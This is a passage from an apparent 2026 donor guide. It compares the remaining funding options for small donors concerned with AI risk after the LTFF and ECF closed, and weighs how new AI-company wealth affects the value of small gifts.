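The test did less harm than Sempere feared because funding is fungible. If a large funder gave less to a well-known charity because the ECF had funded it, the large funder could spend the savings on something obscure. Townsend expected roughly this, with small donors funding a larger share of the legible work. The test did more harm when nobody else would have funded the ECF's choice, because the ECF's grant then freed no money for obscure projects.

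## Where can a small donor give for AI risk now?

In 2026 GWWC lost both of the funds it recommended for catastrophic risks. Longview closed the ECF to concentrate on major donors, and in August EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing too. The decisions appear to have been separate, but both were made because the grantmakers had come to see other work as a better use of their time. Neither team blamed a lack of money.

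Several funds are still open to small donors. GWWC has not finished assessing any of the grantmakers behind them.

### Why the LTFF closed

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explained the decision in EA Funds' announcement and said the other managers might not agree with all of it. By then, other funders ran large programmes of the same kind, and the LTFF's managers had other projects they thought would do more good.

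Handling the LTFF's many small applications takes full-time staff, but Parikh thought full-time grantmakers rarely learn enough about any one area to back a promising idea that others overlook. The fund had therefore relied on people who mostly did research or ran organisations and made grants on the side.

The last difficulty was legal. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, carried risks for CEA, and he found himself avoiding ideas that would be awkward for it. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work within it.

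EA Funds did not give the LTFF's name to a new team. Parikh argued that the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, so new managers should have to earn their own reputation.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. The old managers kept control of about $2.8 million, and the remaining $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). Most of the managers' share was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform for large donors. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) listed about $2 million from the LTFF for the platform's first round, which would leave roughly $0.8 million for people who had already applied to the LTFF.

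Oliver Habryka, who founded the platform and evaluates projects on it, was also an LTFF manager. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee on the LTFF's money to avoid an apparent conflict of interest. A commenter on the announcement welcomed this but said the bigger conflict was in who would receive the grants, since many applicants in such a small field are friends or former colleagues of the people choosing.

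### The funds that are still open

| Option | Who decides | What it funds | When money moves | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and Resilience Fund | GWWC's researchers, who choose other grantmakers | Catastrophic risks of all kinds | Mostly after assessments in early 2027 | GWWC assesses the grantmakers it relies on |
| TAIF | A full-time team at EA Funds | Early-stage AI projects | Rolling decisions, slower at first | Expected in early 2027 |
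| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Parikh and other grantmakers | AI risk | Partly through Lightcone Commons rounds | None known |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Founders Pledge | Several risks, including AI | No fixed timetable known | Not yet by GWWC |
| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Longview's nuclear team | Nuclear weapons policy, not AI | No fixed timetable known | GWWC's is under way |
| Direct gifts | The donor | Any organisation that accepts them | At once | A few reviews by individuals |

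Money given now to the Risks and Resilience Fund run by Giving What We Can (GWWC) will probably be held for several months. GWWC is waiting for its new assessments before deciding where to send gifts received from October 2026 onwards. If it decides to rely on the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, it will probably send some of the money from the last quarter of 2026 there and hold the rest until the early 2027 assessments are finished. GWWC expects to resume quarterly payments in the second quarter of 2027. If it finds no grantmaker it can rely on, its own researchers will choose projects with expert advice.

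GWWC hoped to finish assessing the nuclear fund by December, but it did not appear to have published a result by 6 December. Even a favourable result would not help a donor who wants to fund AI work soon, because the early payment would go to nuclear policy.

The TAIF is the nearest replacement for the LTFF. It is run full-time by Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. The fund mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, and considers biosecurity or nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, most grants are between $10,000 and $150,000. The seed money from the LTFF would cover only six grants at the top of that range, so the fund needs new donations to make many grants that large.

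Anyone can apply to the TAIF at any time. EA Funds promised fast replies but set no target response time, and warned that replies would be slower in the first few months. It also promised quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026, and asked donors to judge the fund by them. None appeared to be out by early December. The fund is on GWWC's donation platform, although Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says GWWC has not evaluated it.

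The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) grew out of the LTFF and has more of its old team than the TAIF does. Parikh is the ARM Fund's managing director, and some of the other LTFF managers planned to keep making grants there part-time. Donors who gave to the LTFF because they trusted its managers have more reason to choose the ARM Fund.

Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's nonprofit, now hosts the ARM Fund, according to the donation page *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares its approach to venture capital. The managers accept that many projects will fail if a few might have very large effects. They also consider what an organisation could do with extra money, which may be less impressive than its past work. The fund has listed Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, among the people involved. Someone in his position knows the field well, but also has colleagues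 and competitors who need grants.

Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is broader. Founders Pledge reports in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* that the fund directed over $1 million to projects on the risks of frontier AI in six months. It is a serious option for a donor who wants to support AI work and doesn't mind funding other causes too. Founders Pledge also advertised doubled donations for the giving season. A donor who is counting on that should check whether the offer covers this fund and whether the matching money would have gone to charity anyway.

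Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund is mainly for major donors, but anyone can give to it through Giving What We Can (GWWC). GWWC lists the fund as a "supported" programme, which means it works on an important problem and looks reasonably promising from public information. This is a lower standard than a recommendation.

Nuclear work does seem short of money. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, a nuclear consortium that Longview helped launch received nearly 500 applications in its first round. It awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the $68 million requested in proposals it considered promising.

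Direct gifts are the fastest option, but the donor has to vet the recipients. In *GiveWell for AI safety*, Manifund, a platform where charitable projects raise money from the public, looked into reviewing AI safety groups for donors. It found that a handful of people had reviewed organisations one by one, while Open Philanthropy and Longview had published only their criteria.

### Networks in which donors keep control

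Members of a donor network share research or make decisions together, but each keeps control of their own money. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, argues for such networks over pooled funds. If advisers pool many people's money and spend it according to one view, unusual projects that only a few of those donors would have supported may get nothing. This drawback matters less to a donor who has no strong view of their own.

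Lightcone Commons tries to let funders share research while choosing separately what to fund. It uses a method that funders had already used to distribute over $100 million. Each evaluator ranks projects and estimates how much money each project should get before the next becomes a better use of funds. Funders can rank projects themselves, or rank the evaluators and let them choose. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

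Suppose Ana has $3 million to give and Ben has $1 million. Acting alone, Ana would give a project up to $100,000, and Ben would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so Ana pays $75,000 and Ben pays $25,000. Ben pays the last $50,000 alone. Because they agree on the split in advance, neither gains as much by holding back and hoping the other will pay. Nobody can veto a grant someone else wants to make.

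Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026 and another round every three months. He invites people who give at least $100,000 a year and wants a good chance that a new funder will distribute at least $50,000 in the next round, although the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, said the only restriction on taking part was being trusted with confidential information. Habryka suggests spending about ten hours deciding which evaluators to trust, or 50 hours choosing projects directly.

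A small donor can take part only indirectly, by giving to the ARM Fund, which planned to put about $2 million into the first round. Part of the gift would in effect replace other funders' money, because with a bigger budget the ARM Fund pays a larger share of the projects it supports jointly with them.

Small donors also can't use Longview's private funds, which are for donors of more than $100,000. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund of that name supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, while the ECF made 22 grants in about its first two years. One commenter on Longview Philanthropy's 2025 appeal endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but expected the Digital Sentience Fund, another of the private funds, to pay for unfocused work. The Digital Sentience Fund's manager disagreed. Outsiders can't tell who was right because they can't see the reports on either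 fund.

Manifund is much more open. Anyone can look through the projects on its site and give a small amount to one of them. It also offers regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field and lets that person make grants without a committee. Manifund has suggested this option to people who give more than $50,000 a year.

Giving circles, whose members meet and choose grants together, would suit small donors in principle, but there seems to be no public circle for AI risk that someone with $500 can join. Meta Charity Funders, a well-known circle that Lundin once led, funds projects that help other charities across many causes. A few friends could start their own circle, share the reading and each give to whatever convinces them.

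### What new AI wealth does to a small gift

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

Much more money may come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charitable purposes, worth $75 billion at that valuation, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the company's employees take part in a donation-matching programme.

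Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that this was a projection. Most of the money may go to other causes, but if 2% went to AI safety, that would be $800 million a year, twice what Coefficient Giving spent on it in 2025.

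This is a good reason to think a small gift does less than it used to. Large funders will already have paid for the best-known projects, so an extra $1,000 goes to a lower-priority project. More money also doesn't immediately create more good organisations. If the main shortage is of founders and experienced staff, some new donations will go to weaker projects or sit unspent.

But some groups can't take the new money without losing the independence that the ECF's second test was meant to protect. The essay on unhobbled donors gives the example of METR, which cannot accept money from the OpenAI Foundation. Stan pointed out that if independent scrutiny relies on donors whose wealth is in AI shares, a fall in those shares could cut its funding even if no company tries to influence it. Small donors can help with both problems, but only by giving to groups that need independent money.

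Speed also matters, because pledged shares aren't cash and employees usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell. A small project may need money before then. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety. If they distribute $1 billion a year, each has to place $17 million to $33 million, which leaves little time for a $10,000 request. A small donor gains from this only if their money reaches projects faster, and money waiting in the Risks and Resilience Fund doesn't.

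Political work is another funding gap. In the US, ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3)s, can do only limited lobbying. 501(c)(4)s can lobby freely, but gifts to them are not tax-deductible, and many foundations can't or won't support them. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post, compares more than $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 by the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). This somewhat exaggerates the difference, since it compares a whole industry with one group. The new wealth may not close the funding gap, because Anthropic says that the shares in its public benefit fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving.

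Finally, the money may not arrive. Anthropic's listing met only one of Berger's two conditions, share prices can fall, and the founders' pledges are reportedly not legally binding. This is a weaker reason to keep giving than the others, because Coefficient Giving's existing budget is large. A small gift to a well-known research organisation has probably lost much of its value, but one to a new project or an independent watchdog has lost much less.

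### Which option suits which donor

**Someone who wants to defer to others' judgment** should not spend long on the choice. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, advised small donors against doing too much research. *Donation guide*, an AI safety guide from June 2025, suggests that people with up to $1,000 and less than an hour give to a fund or enter a donor lottery. Someone who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 lottery has a 1% chance of deciding where the whole pot goes. The expected amount they direct is still $1,000, but they need to do serious research only if they win.

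The Risks and Resilience Fund is the best fit for this donor if they accept the delay and the mix of causes. They could also keep the money and decide when GWWC publishes its assessments in 2027. They would lose little time and could still change their mind, but they would have to remember to give.

**Someone who wants to fund only AI work, and soon,** should choose between the TAIF and the ARM Fund. The ARM Fund's managers have a long record of making small AI grants. The TAIF has full-time staff, which may help it avoid the LTFF's slow replies and thin records, but nobody can judge its grants yet. A donor who can wait a few weeks should read the TAIF's first report before deciding. For a donor who can't wait, the ARM Fund's longer record gives it a slight edge.

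**Someone who knows the field** may do better by giving directly than through a fund. EA Funds accepts that some well-connected donors can, although most will miss projects that haven't yet attracted attention. Mowshowitz likewise encouraged donors to use their local knowledge. A researcher who has seen a colleague do excellent unpaid work knows something a distant grantmaker doesn't, though friendship can bias the researcher's judgement.

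Michael Dickens gives a more systematic example in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). He first decided that misaligned AI was the biggest existential risk, then chose policy and advocacy within AI, and finally compared organisations. Readers can disagree with one step and still use the rest. A commenter on the post about political giving argued that the choice between research and advocacy matters more than an organisation's tax status, and named Palisade Research and PauseAI US as ordinary charities that do advocacy and were short of money.

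Some political groups may not suit small donors. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more in 2026. Another group recommended in the same post had started with $20 million from Anthropic, so donors who want a group independent of AI companies might prefer to give elsewhere. The tax disadvantage of giving to a lobbying group may be smaller than it looks. From 2026, US donors who itemise their deductions get no federal deduction on the first 0.5% of their income that they give to charity. For an itemiser with an income of $100,000 and no other donations, a $500 gift therefore costs the same whether it goes to a research charity or a lobbying group.
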